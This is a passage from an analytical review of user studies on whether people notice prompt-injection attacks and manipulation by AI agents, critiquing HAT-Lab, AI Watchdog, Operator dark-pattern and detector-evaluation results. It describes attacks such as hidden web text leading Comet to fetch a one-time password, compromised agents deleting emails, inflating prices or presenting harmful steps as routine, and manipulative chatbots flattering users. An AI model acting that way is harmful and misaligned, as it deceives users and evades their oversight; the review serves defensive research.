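The researchers cite the programming scenarios as the most dramatic version of the paradox. When the agent recommended a malicious package, no professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of general users. When it assessed a candidate's code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of general users noticed something. These percentages probably come from very small groups, since 8.1% and 13.5% would match three and five of 37 general users, and 9.1% would match two of 22 professionals.

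If so, the package result depends on three people. Suppose expertise made no difference and any three of the 59 participants were equally likely to be the ones who noticed. The chance that all three would be general users is (37 × 36 × 35) / (59 × 58 × 57), or about 24%, so chance could plausibly explain why none of the professionals noticed.

The labels may also misstate participants' expertise. The researchers recommended the programming scenarios for technical professionals or people with more than three years of coding experience, so many of the "general users" in those scenarios may have been experienced programmers with other job titles. The researchers also counted the sample's 24 healthcare workers as general users, although they were probably the experts in the scenario with the depression questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that they defined expertise by technical background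 and that the paradox might not hold in other fields.

The result for education is statistically stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.64% of tasks, compared with 10.68% for those with less education (p = 0.0028). But an advanced degree in an unrelated field doesn't help someone judge a software package, and the researchers compared ten traits one at a time. Participants over 34 also noticed something less often than younger ones (5.49% against 9.43%), and they may have been more likely to have advanced degrees. Analyzing education and age together could have separated their effects.

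The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that technical professionals showed no sign of being better at noticing. The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about two percentage points to a disadvantage of seven or eight. An employer could not count on much more protection from putting a programmer in charge of an agent.

### Trust during the task and trust beforehand

Trust had one of the strongest statistical links with noticing. Across all three warning groups, participants who reported low trust in the agent's output (1 or 2 on a five-point scale) noticed something in 23.19% of tasks, compared with 7.02% for those who reported 3 or higher.

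The researchers treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but noticing the problem may have caused the low trust. Participants rated their trust after the agent had finished its work. Someone who had found "Universität" in an English cover letter would have good reason to say they did not trust the letter.

The same objection applies more strongly to another supposed predictor, whether the output matched the participant's expectations. People who said it matched poorly noticed something in 24.29% of tasks, compared with 6.91% for the rest. But saying that a letter did not look as expected is nearly the same answer as saying that it contained something unusual.

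Testing whether distrust helps people notice attacks requires measuring trust before participants see the agent's work, or changing it experimentally. HAT-Lab's opening survey asked about trust, which was one of ten traits compared and made no difference. Participants with low initial trust noticed something in 8.21% of tasks, and those with high initial trust in 8.33%. A self-reported habit of checking AI output made no difference either (8.22% and 8.26%), nor did confidence in spotting problems.

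In another table in the paper, however, the 85 people who noticed something at least once had started with lower average trust than everyone else (3.68 versus 3.96), a difference of only 0.28 on a five-point scale. They were also more likely to have had bad experiences with AI. The researchers use this table to argue that a "security mindset", a general habit of scepticism, protects people. Yet they also cite the flat results for initial trust and checking habits as evidence that people's views of their own readiness are worthless. It is hard to argue both, at least for trust.

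The researchers' other evidence for the security mindset is what participants said they had relied on. Those who chose "personal judgment" noticed something in 19.6% of tasks. The researchers compare this with 14.1% for all participants, which includes the personal-judgment group. The remaining participants noticed something in 10.8% of tasks, so the difference is larger than the paper suggests. But participants answered this question after the task, as with the trust rating, and someone who has just caught a mistake is likely to say they used their own judgment.

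Even if low trust did make people more observant, nearly four in five of the tasks where someone noticed something unusual came with moderate or high trust. Participants noticed something in 16 of the 69 low-trust tasks and 59 of the 840 others. In the remaining 53 low-trust tasks, they reported nothing unusual.

Participants rated the medical scenario as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The researchers conclude that people recognise a risky task and still don't behave more safely. But on the cover-letter form, the only one the paper prints, the severity question comes after the attack is revealed. If the medical form followed the same order, the ratings don't show that participants recognised the risk while they were working. The study also didn't measure whether they took any protective action.

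### Six thinking patterns

The researchers propose six habits of thought that lead users to miss attacks. They illustrate each one with a comment from a participant.

| Pattern | What the user does | Comment used as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on the job and has no attention left for security | An IT professional saw no risk alerts because they were busy solving problems |
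| Partial verification | Checks the first few results and trusts the rest | A student checked only the first few matches |
| Utility override | Accepts risks because the agent is useful | An IT professional had security concerns but saw how much manual work agents save |
| Transparency preference | Takes a warning as a sign of a good system | An expert user said that a warning increased their sense of safety |
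| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe | A participant said that AI needs only your information and does the rest |
| Vigilance degradation | Becomes less careful after good experiences | A teacher used to double-check AI but found this agent "just fine" |

Partial verification and vigilance degradation resemble automation complacency, and algorithmic adherence resembles automation bias. The comments make the patterns believable, and partial verification would explain how someone could miss a single German word in one of several letters.

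The comments do not show how common the patterns are or whether they caused anyone to miss an attack. The researchers do not report how many participants showed each pattern, how they sorted the comments, or whether people who noticed attacks made similar remarks. Some comments also fit their labels only loosely. The IT professional quoted for tunnelling was explaining why they had missed the risk alerts, not the attack itself. The comment about saving manual work is an opinion about AI and gives no reason for overlooking anything.

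The researchers suggest that the patterns reinforce each other in sequence, with a user finding the agent useful, checking less, seeing it continue to succeed and eventually leaving all judgement to it. A study would have to follow the same people over time to show this. The evidence here comes from remarks by different people after a session of about 40 minutes, and the researchers call for studies that last weeks or months.

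### Numbers that do not agree

The most serious conflict is in the sizes of the warning groups. The methods section reports random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, while the results tables use groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but random assignment with equal chances would almost never put 183 people in one group. The paper does not explain the difference. Participants may have had unequal chances of getting each warning, or the researchers may have regrouped them afterwards, for instance by which warnings they actually saw. Regrouping would undermine any comparison between warnings, because people who see an alert may differ from people who don't.

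The number of tasks in which someone noticed something also differs within the paper. The rates by warning group imply 128, but the comparison of ten traits, which is the source of the figures on trust and education, implies only 75. These cannot be the same measure, because 85 people noticed something at least once, so the total should be at least 85. The smaller count may include only those who answered yes and leave out those who were unsure, but the paper does not say so. Either way, the noticing rates for trust and education are not directly comparable with the rates for the warning groups.

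The p-values for the 85 people who noticed something differ between the text and the table:

| Difference from those who noticed nothing | p-value in the text | p-value in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Lower initial trust | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| More checking of AI output | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| More bad experiences with AI | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

Only the second row changes a conclusion, because 0.045 is below the usual threshold of 0.05 and 0.054 is not. Other p-values look wrong for Fisher's exact test, which the researchers say they used. For example, they report 0.3467 for the comparison of 8.21% with 8.33%, but the test should give a value near 1 for rates this close.

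The 2.7% figure also has two meanings. In the introduction, it is the share of users who correctly identified an attack, which fits the definitions in the methods section. A later passage and an appendix call it the perception rate, the researchers' term for how often users noticed an attack. A reader who relied on those passages would conclude that people noticed attacks about a third as often as the main tables indicate.

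These conflicts weaken the comparisons more than the main result. Participants reported something unusual in either 75 or 128 of the 909 tasks, so they reported nothing unusual in at least 85% of them. The 909 tasks include those done with reminders and alerts.

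## Three warnings tested on users of compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, participants who got reminders or alerts were more than twice as likely to notice something as those who saw only the opening disclaimer.

The disclaimer, modelled on cookie banners, was a general notice of possible risks that appeared once, at the start of the experiment. The reminder was a small icon with a warning that came with each of the agent's replies. It stayed visible without interrupting work, much like the lock symbol in a browser's address bar. The alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

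Participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder (36 of 180) and 25.0% with the alert (45 of 180). They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

The gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is probably not due to chance. Even if each person's three tasks count as a single observation, the p-value for the reminder against the disclaimer is about 0.02. This assumes random assignment, which the paper's conflicting group sizes put in doubt. The researchers also rank the alert above the reminder, but a gap of nine tasks in 180 could easily be due to chance (p-value of about 0.26).

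Since no group worked without a warning, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer, which only 24% of users noticed, had any effect.

People who noticed something were also more likely to be able to explain it if they saw the alert. They identified the attack in about 31 of 45 cases with the alert and 15 of 47 with the disclaimer. The alert may have directed them to the right piece of output, but some may have just repeated its contents. After reading in a dialog that an answer is suspicious, a person can report something "unusual or questionable" without having found anything. Participants in the alert group still reported nothing unusual in 135 of their 180 tasks.

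### Why the alert helped more in some tasks

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert | What a check would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with web sources | 9.8% | 50% | Looking up the citations |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% | Reading the letters for odd wording |
| Answer emails | 9.3% | 15% | Finding traces of messages the agent had deleted |
| Compare transport options | 7.9% | 15% | Getting the competitor's fare from another source |

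The percentages for the alert are consistent with groups of about 20 people, so 50% is probably ten people and 15% is probably three. The web search and email tasks were in the same set, so the same people did both, and the difference in results can't be due to one task having more careful participants. Chance is harder to rule out, because the p-value is between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how many people noticed something in both tasks.

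The researchers attribute the differences to how much effort checking takes. They say an interrupted user can quickly check a letter's format or a search result, but reviewing travel options or verifying that an email is authentic takes more effort than most people can manage. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make checking easy.

Research in other settings gives this some support. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, cites five earlier experiments with 731 people. In those experiments, explanations of an AI system's answers reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

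But the HAT-Lab study did not measure how much effort checking took, or vary that effort while keeping the attack the same. The platform logged participants' actions with timestamps, so its logs may be enough to compare how long people spent checking in each task.

The tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the results. In the email and transport tasks, users may have had no way to find the evidence, whereas a cover letter or search answer stays on the screen after the alert, so users can reread it. Familiarity may also matter, because many people have heard that chatbots invent citations, but few know that a tool's description can make an agent inflate a price.

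The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If checking is too much work, a product could put a link to the competitor's fare beside the comparison. Giving half the users in the transport task such a link would test the researchers' explanation. If the evidence is gone, the product needs a record that the agent can't delete.

### What triggered the alert, and what a real detector would change

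The researchers say the alert appeared "upon suspicious agent output", but they don't name a detector or rule that decided what was suspicious, and they report no error rate. Since they had planted every attack in advance, they could have timed the alerts to match. Every agent in the experiment was compromised, so no participant saw a false alarm about an uncompromised agent.

Real detectors make many more mistakes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen of them on the text that tools return to an agent. Liu collected 339 harmless outputs by running the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 78.5% of these outputs. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5%, including a bank's confirmation that read "Password updated." It flagged at least one harmless output in 59.8% of the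 tasks.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Liu set each detector to flag only 1% of harmless outputs, the detectors caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of injected AgentDojo outputs. Scores on one benchmark poorly predicted scores on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older test set, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably do better.

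A detector can also do well on standard attacks but miss ones that depend on context. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% and 69% of the injected outputs in the main AgentDojo test, with almost no false alarms at their default settings. But Prompt Guard 2 was one of the two filters that could not pick out the false claims of authority in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails. An alert based on it would therefore often not appear for such an email.

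Suppose people notice 25.0% of attacks when an alert appears and 8.6% when it doesn't. By a rough calculation, they would notice about 22% of attacks overall with the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test, which caught 82.2%, and about 9% with PIGuard. With the plain reminder, which needs no detector, people noticed 20.0%.

Even these estimates favor the alert, because they don't account for false alarms teaching people to dismiss it (habituation) or for people taking the absence of an alert to mean that the output is safe.

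### A warning that changed decisions but not reports

The AI Watchdog experiment tested warnings from a real, imperfect classifier and measured what people then did. It used a manipulative chatbot rather than injected instructions or a compromised agent. The participants, 150 adults in the United States, used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted it to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies by flattering them, favouring one brand, claiming human memories, introducing topics they had not raised, or encouraging something harmful.

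The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group received no help. Two groups first read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups saw live warnings from an animated dog, which barked, named the suspected kind of manipulation and asked a question about the reply. One of them could dismiss the warning, and the other had to answer the question in writing before continuing.

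| Help given | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written answer required | 63.0% |

Only the group with the dismissable warning differed significantly from the group with no help after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.004). The two groups with live warnings did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that requiring an answer weakens a warning. But it gives reason to doubt that making a warning harder to skip automatically makes it more protective.

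The dismissable warning changed people's choices even though the classifier behind it was often wrong. In the group that saw this warning, the classifier missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised 4.1 warnings on other replies, so about a third of its warnings were false alarms when judged against the script. This result is more encouraging for real detectors than Liu's figures suggest, although manipulation was far more common in this experiment than injected instructions are likely to be in ordinary use.

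The effect was clear in one choice, where the chatbot praised a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than a nearby alternative. Both hotels had links to their Google listings. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. This fits the idea that warnings work when checking is easy, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not vary how hard checking was. When people could simply decline a suggestion, lower compliance may also mean that they had become warier of everything the chatbot proposed.

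Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted ones, and none of the warnings significantly increased flagging. Those who saw live warnings may have felt no need to flag a message that had already triggered one. But when participants were asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, the group with the dismissable warning gave an average of 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for the group with no warning.

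HAT-Lab recorded whether participants reported something unusual, which may not show how much its warnings protected them. A participant might distrust an answer and ignore it without reporting anything, or report an odd citation and still submit the answer.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to show people live warnings during their own use of ChatGPT and Claude. Every participant first had a period without warnings, so growing familiarity with the study could explain part of any later change.

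### Warnings that raise trust

At the end of the HAT-Lab session, participants reported how their trust in AI systems had changed. Among those who missed the attacks, people who had seen reminders or alerts often described a greater rise in trust.

The researchers take this as support for the thinking pattern they call transparency preference. If they are right, a warning could make people who miss an attack more willing to rely on the agent next time. Most participants wanted warnings like these, with 61.1% asking for real-time warnings about risky output and 55.8% for periodic reminders.

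The evidence for this effect is limited. Participants answered one question about AI systems in general, after all three tasks, and someone whose tasks seemed to go well might report more trust regardless of the warning. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't separate the warning's effect from that of how well the tasks seemed to go. The AI Watchdog experiment did include a group that saw no warning, and trust in AI did not differ significantly between its five conditions (p = 0.668). With 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

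The alert group rated the experience as the most pleasant, which the researchers also take as evidence that users welcome useful interruptions. But most of the increase in ratings came from people who missed the attack despite the alert. They gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 from those in the alert group who noticed it. Among people who missed the attack, the average was 4.12 with the disclaimer. Among those who noticed it, ratings were almost the same with the disclaimer (3.86) and the reminder (3.87) as with the alert.

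The researchers also cite participants' willingness to recommend the system, but in the questionnaire they asked whether participants would recommend the *experiment* as a way to raise awareness of AI safety. A person could answer yes and still dislike being interrupted by an agent.

### Learning from a simulated attack

The researchers propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people experience a harmless attack and learn from it. As evidence, they report that over 90% of those who noticed an attack in the reminder and alert groups said they would be more cautious in future. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "deceived users", although it comes from users who had noticed an attack.

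Participants stated these intentions minutes after finishing the tasks, when few people would say they planned to be less careful. The researchers did not test anyone later, and participants' self-reported checking habits had already proved a poor predictor of who noticed attacks.

The existing data might allow a first test of whether experience helps people notice attacks. Each participant faced three attacks, so if experience helps, participants should notice the attack more often in the third task than in the first, after adjusting for differences between the tasks. A stronger test would present a new attack weeks later to people who had used the simulator and people who hadn't. It would also need uncompromised agents to measure false alarms.

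The briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment provide some behavioural evidence on advance training. Compliance was about 12 percentage points lower in both briefing groups than in the group with no help, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.073 for each). Participants who also wrote an example of manipulation, the closest the study came to hands-on practice, complied about as often as those who only read the briefing. Participants began the tasks straight after the briefing, so the experiment did not test how long any benefit would last.

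## Watching a web agent work on manipulative pages

*Are You Sure?* asked about an agent's work after it had finished. Someone who watches an agent while it works may be able to stop it before it does harm. Tang and colleagues tested how well people do this on web pages with dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. Examples include a pre-ticked box that consents to advertising and a false countdown timer beside a product.

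The dark patterns study contained no injected instructions, so it is only indirect evidence of whether people would notice one. Designers create dark patterns to influence people, so the patterns have to be visible, and they work through layout, colour and emphasis as well as words. An injected instruction need not be visible to people because it only has to reach the agent. Kohlbrenner, quoted in a University of Washington news article, says that attacks on agents are to some extent the ones people would use against a human, "but tailored for machines".

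### Eight tasks alone and eight with a recording of Operator

The researchers built 16 websites in the style of popular shopping, social media and video services. Each site had one task, such as buying paper towels or cancelling a subscription, and one dark pattern. They recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth and ran the sessions over Zoom. Each participant did eight tasks alone, using a fictional identity, and oversaw OpenAI's Operator as it did the other eight. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

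To keep the agent's behaviour the same for everyone, the researchers recorded Operator doing the tasks and showed participants the video. One panel showed the agent's plan as text, and the other showed its actions in the browser. Participants could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approving what Operator did, and skipping it counted as disagreeing. The paper's introduction describes a watch mode in which users can override and resume the agent, but participants watching the recording could not scroll a page or correct a step.

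Participants probably worked out early on that the study was about deceptive design, because the questionnaire after every task defined the term and asked whether they had just seen any. The varied order should have spread this effect over both conditions, but knowing the topic may have made people more careful in both.

The table shows how often participants avoided each pattern. The last column shows what Operator did in an earlier phase of the study, when it ran without a supervisor.

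| Dark pattern | What the page contained | Alone | Overseeing | Operator unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Pre-ticked consent to advertising | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick question | Consent box with confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure | Subscription that required sharing personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information | Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
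| Forced registration | Sign-up form that blocked commenting | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Bait and switch | Adverts that looked like search results | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Hiding information | Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided |
| Nagging | Repeated pop-up asking for location | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Emotional manipulation | Health slogan in a product description | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
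| Visual emphasis | Premium plan in large, bold type | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Scarcity | Claim that only two items were left | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Social proof | Claim that over 300 people had bought the item | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| Adding steps | Long cancellation process | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
| Choice overload | Privacy setting among very many options | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
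| Urgency | Countdown timer | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
| Shaming | Guilt-inducing cancellation button | 100% | 100% | Avoided |

The percentages fit groups of 10 to 12 people. In total, people working alone avoided the pattern in 127 of 176 task attempts (72%), and people overseeing Operator avoided it in 148 of 176 (84%). Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks. The table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone avoided the pattern with or without oversight, and a slightly worse result in two. Tran's university news article, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, reports that supervisors fell for the patterns more often, the opposite of what the researchers found.

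The figures for single patterns are weak evidence. Each participant encountered each pattern only once, so the two columns compare different people. The largest gain, for bad defaults, is from 4 of 12 people to 8 of 10. Its p-value is about 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for 16 comparisons.

### How much of the gain came from the agent

If the recordings matched Operator's unsupervised runs, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns without help. On those 11, people working alone succeeded in 109 of 121 tasks (90%) and overseers in 119 of 121 (98%). An overseer could succeed on these tasks by letting the video play. For instance, when the site added an extra pack of paper towels to the cart, seven of the ten people working alone removed it. All 12 overseers ended up with the right order, but Operator may have been responsible for that.

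On the other five patterns, Operator stopped and asked, so the person's decision mattered more. People avoided the pattern in 18 of 55 tasks (33%) when working alone and 29 of 55 (53%) when overseeing the agent. Most of that gain came from the two tasks with a consent box, where 9 of 23 people working alone avoided the pattern, compared with 17 of 21 overseers. This comparison slightly favors the overseers, because people working alone had to untick the box themselves. Overseers were watching a video and had no box to untick, so the researchers must have accepted an objection or a skip instead.

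In the remaining three tasks, people could avoid the pattern only by giving up on subscribing or commenting. Overseers did so in 12 of 34 cases, about as often as people working alone (9 of 32). Even with an agent that stopped at the right moment, most people let it go ahead rather than abandon the task. Some may have thought this a reasonable trade-off. One participant pointed out that some websites do require an account before people can post.

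The study also could not measure a false alarm rate, because every website contained a dark pattern. Overseers often ended a task when Operator did something they had not expected, which the researchers describe as a conservative strategy. This strategy would have looked less successful if half the websites had contained no dark patterns. Overseers also lost nothing by skipping a video, whereas a user who stops a real agent still has to complete the task, such as buying paper towels.

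Participants could also avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. A shopper who chose a different pack of staples because of its price avoided the scarcity claim whether or not they had read it. When the researchers categorized participants' explanations for their successes as overseers, 17 of the explanations fell under not having noticed the dark pattern because of the pace or the limited view of the screen.

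### What people caught by watching, and what they missed

Overseers typically intervened at the first step that surprised them, such as when Operator accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Several participants treated such text similarly when working alone. Five said they scanned a page quickly for anything that "jumps out". People may therefore expect more care from an agent than from themselves, which would help explain why they caught more consent boxes as overseers.

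Watching also caused people to miss things, because they narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, and their evidence for it comes from interviews and questionnaires. Four participants said they had looked only at the product Operator selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. Another said the agent had clicked on one item and "I did not even see other ones". One overseer accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided the bags might be too small.

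In questionnaires, participants reported seeing no deceptive design after 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did themselves. This difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2, even treating every answer as independent). Operator may also have bypassed some of the deceptive patterns, leaving fewer for overseers to see.

The video could explain part of the tunnelling. Overseers saw only what Operator had displayed, in a smaller window than they would have had if browsing themselves, and the researchers attribute three failures to details that overseers missed as a result. Users supervising a live agent could open the page and look around if something made them suspicious.

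The other main drawback was mental effort. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the browser, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and one assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that this guesswork took attention away from the page. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about approving actions, listing the agent's plan, current state and earlier steps among the things a supervisor has to keep in mind. But Tang and colleagues did not measure workload in either condition, so overseeing a task may still have been less tiring than doing it.

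They did not track participants' eyes either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people who wore smart glasses while a coding agent wrote short Python functions for them. Some functions contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

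Gaze did not reliably predict who would find a defect. Across all participants, those who resolved one moved their eyes less, making about 147 fixations a minute compared with 167 for those who didn't. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another, the relationship was reversed. Time was a better predictor. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. People who found the defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

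This experiment involved ordinary coding errors and no attack, but it gives reason to doubt safeguards that check only whether someone is present, such as OpenAI's Watch Mode. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the same concern, noting that watch modes may still leave users complacent or distracted.

### From dark patterns to injected instructions

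As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people watched a browser agent during an actual prompt injection. The HAT-Lab experiment comes closest, but it did not test whether participants would stop the agent in time.

Other studies cover parts of this question. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the effects of injected text through to the user's decision, but its users were simulated, and the paper warns against treating its authorisation rates as estimates for real people. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tests software that flags attacks on web agents, but it assumes, rather than observes, a user confirming that a flagged page is harmless. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people stepped in while a web agent worked and whether they then handed control back, but no one attacked the agents.

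Overseers' tendency to follow the agent's path probably carries over to prompt injection. An agent may read a whole page, including a comment or footer the overseer never looks at, so an overseer who sees only the selected product would miss an instruction injected further down.

The habit of stepping in when an agent does something surprising may also carry over, and it could work even when the instruction is invisible. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser company, against Perplexity's Comet browser. The team hid text on a web page, and when the user asked Comet to summarize the page, it went to the user's email and fetched a one-time password. Someone watching might well wonder why a summary required opening their inbox. They would not get that clue from an attack that stays within the task, like the one on the invoice agent.

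People's ability to recognise manipulation on a page is much less likely to carry over to injected instructions. Dark patterns are so familiar that 25 of 29 people shopping without an agent in *SusBench* (2025) thought the planted ones were part of the original websites. Few people have seen an injected instruction, and some cannot see one even when they look.

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) showed 186 people a screenshot of a mobile app with a faint, low-contrast disturbance at the top, designed to mislead agents. Nobody noticed it, and 37.1% still could not see it after being told where to look. Nine other people used the app on their own devices without noticing anything, and only two could faintly make out the text once they knew where it was.

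About 11% of the people shown the screenshot reported something abnormal, such as a missing back button or an odd layout, but nothing related to the attack. This rate is higher than the 8.6% noticing rate in HAT-Lab's disclaimer group, though the materials and questions differed.

The pauses that helped with the consent boxes may not happen in other products either. Operator paused because its developer had instructed it to ask before sensitive steps. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent also asks for approval before sensitive operations, but Comet proceeds on its own once the user has started it.

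In every recording, the plan Operator displayed was also an attempt at the user's task, even though the dark patterns might mislead it. A compromised agent could describe a harmful step as routine, both in its plan and in its closing message. Some overseers in the study relied on the plan alone.

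## Trust, repeated success and checking: experiments with automation and coding assistants

When an agent has done many tasks well, its user has a reason to stop checking its work. HAT-Lab's trust ratings could not show whether trust makes people miss attacks. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled when a system failed and counted the failures people caught. Older experiments used simulated cockpits, and recent ones use coding assistants. Most of the failures were not caused by attackers, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

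### Complacency, bias and the vigilance decrement

An invoice user who opens every export in her first week with a reliable agent and none in her fourth shows automation complacency.

Automation bias can affect even an attentive user. If the invoice agent writes that the file contains only totals, she may read the message closely and still mistakenly rely on it, sending the file without opening it. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person does the wrong thing because the system recommended it.

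The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection during a long watch for rare events. A guard watching an empty car park on a monitor can suffer from it without trusting any machine. Researchers have also found it in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control. A break may restore the guard's attention for a while, but it would not give the complacent invoice user a reason to open the export.

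Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

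### Forty people in a flight simulation

The evidence about competing tasks goes back to two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants caught them.

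The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine alternated in reliability. Both groups had been watching for equally long, so the vigilance decrement alone can't explain the difference. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

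The constant-reliability condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so steady performance may be enough to make people relax, even if the system performs badly. Perhaps this is because nothing happens that would prompt them to look again.

People who use AI agents usually have something else to do, as did the participants in the simulator condition where monitoring suffered. A product that requires users to watch the agent and do nothing else comes closer to the condition where monitoring didn't suffer, but it loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Even then, the comparison with a cockpit is limited, because anyone who looked could see the simulator's malfunctions, whereas an injected instruction may leave no visible sign on the screen.

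### When it makes sense to check less

Missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey discuss it in their review. Someone who checks a reliable gauge as often as its record warrants will still miss a failure that begins and ends between two checks. To call that person complacent, a researcher needs to know how often they should have checked, which cannot be determined from the detection rate alone.

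One simple standard compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the problem, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake in one export out of 500, a mistake costs $100 to fix, and a quick look at the file catches half of these mistakes. Each look saves an average of 10 cents (1/500 × 0.5 × $100). If it takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, she is right to skip it.

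Before their experiment with smart glasses and a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the AI had been doing well. Some knowingly accepted the risk, while others realised how little they had checked only after something had gone wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

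An attacker undermines the calculation because past tasks are a good guide to *p* only if future tasks resemble them. Someone who has watched the agent handle five hundred honest vendor notes can estimate how often it misreads an honest note, but knows almost nothing about what it will do with a note written to mislead it. The attacker can also raise *L* by targeting the most valuable thing the agent can reach, and lower *d* by making the result pass the checks that people usually do.

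Suppose a successful attack would cost the invoice user $50,000 and her quick look has only a 10% chance of revealing it. If one note in 500 leads to such an attack, the look saves an average of $10, ten times what it costs. If the figure is one in 50,000, it saves 10 cents, and she is right to skip it again. She can't tell from her own experience which rate is true, because even at the higher one she would have an 82% chance of getting through her first 100 notes without an attack (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82).

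So a user can correctly judge how reliable her agent is with ordinary material and still be very vulnerable to injected instructions. Telling her to trust it less would not fix this, because her trust may already match how often it makes ordinary errors.

### Defects that passed the automatic checks

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows what happens when people do check. Each of the 36 participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote code with a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the remaining task, it wrote code with a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

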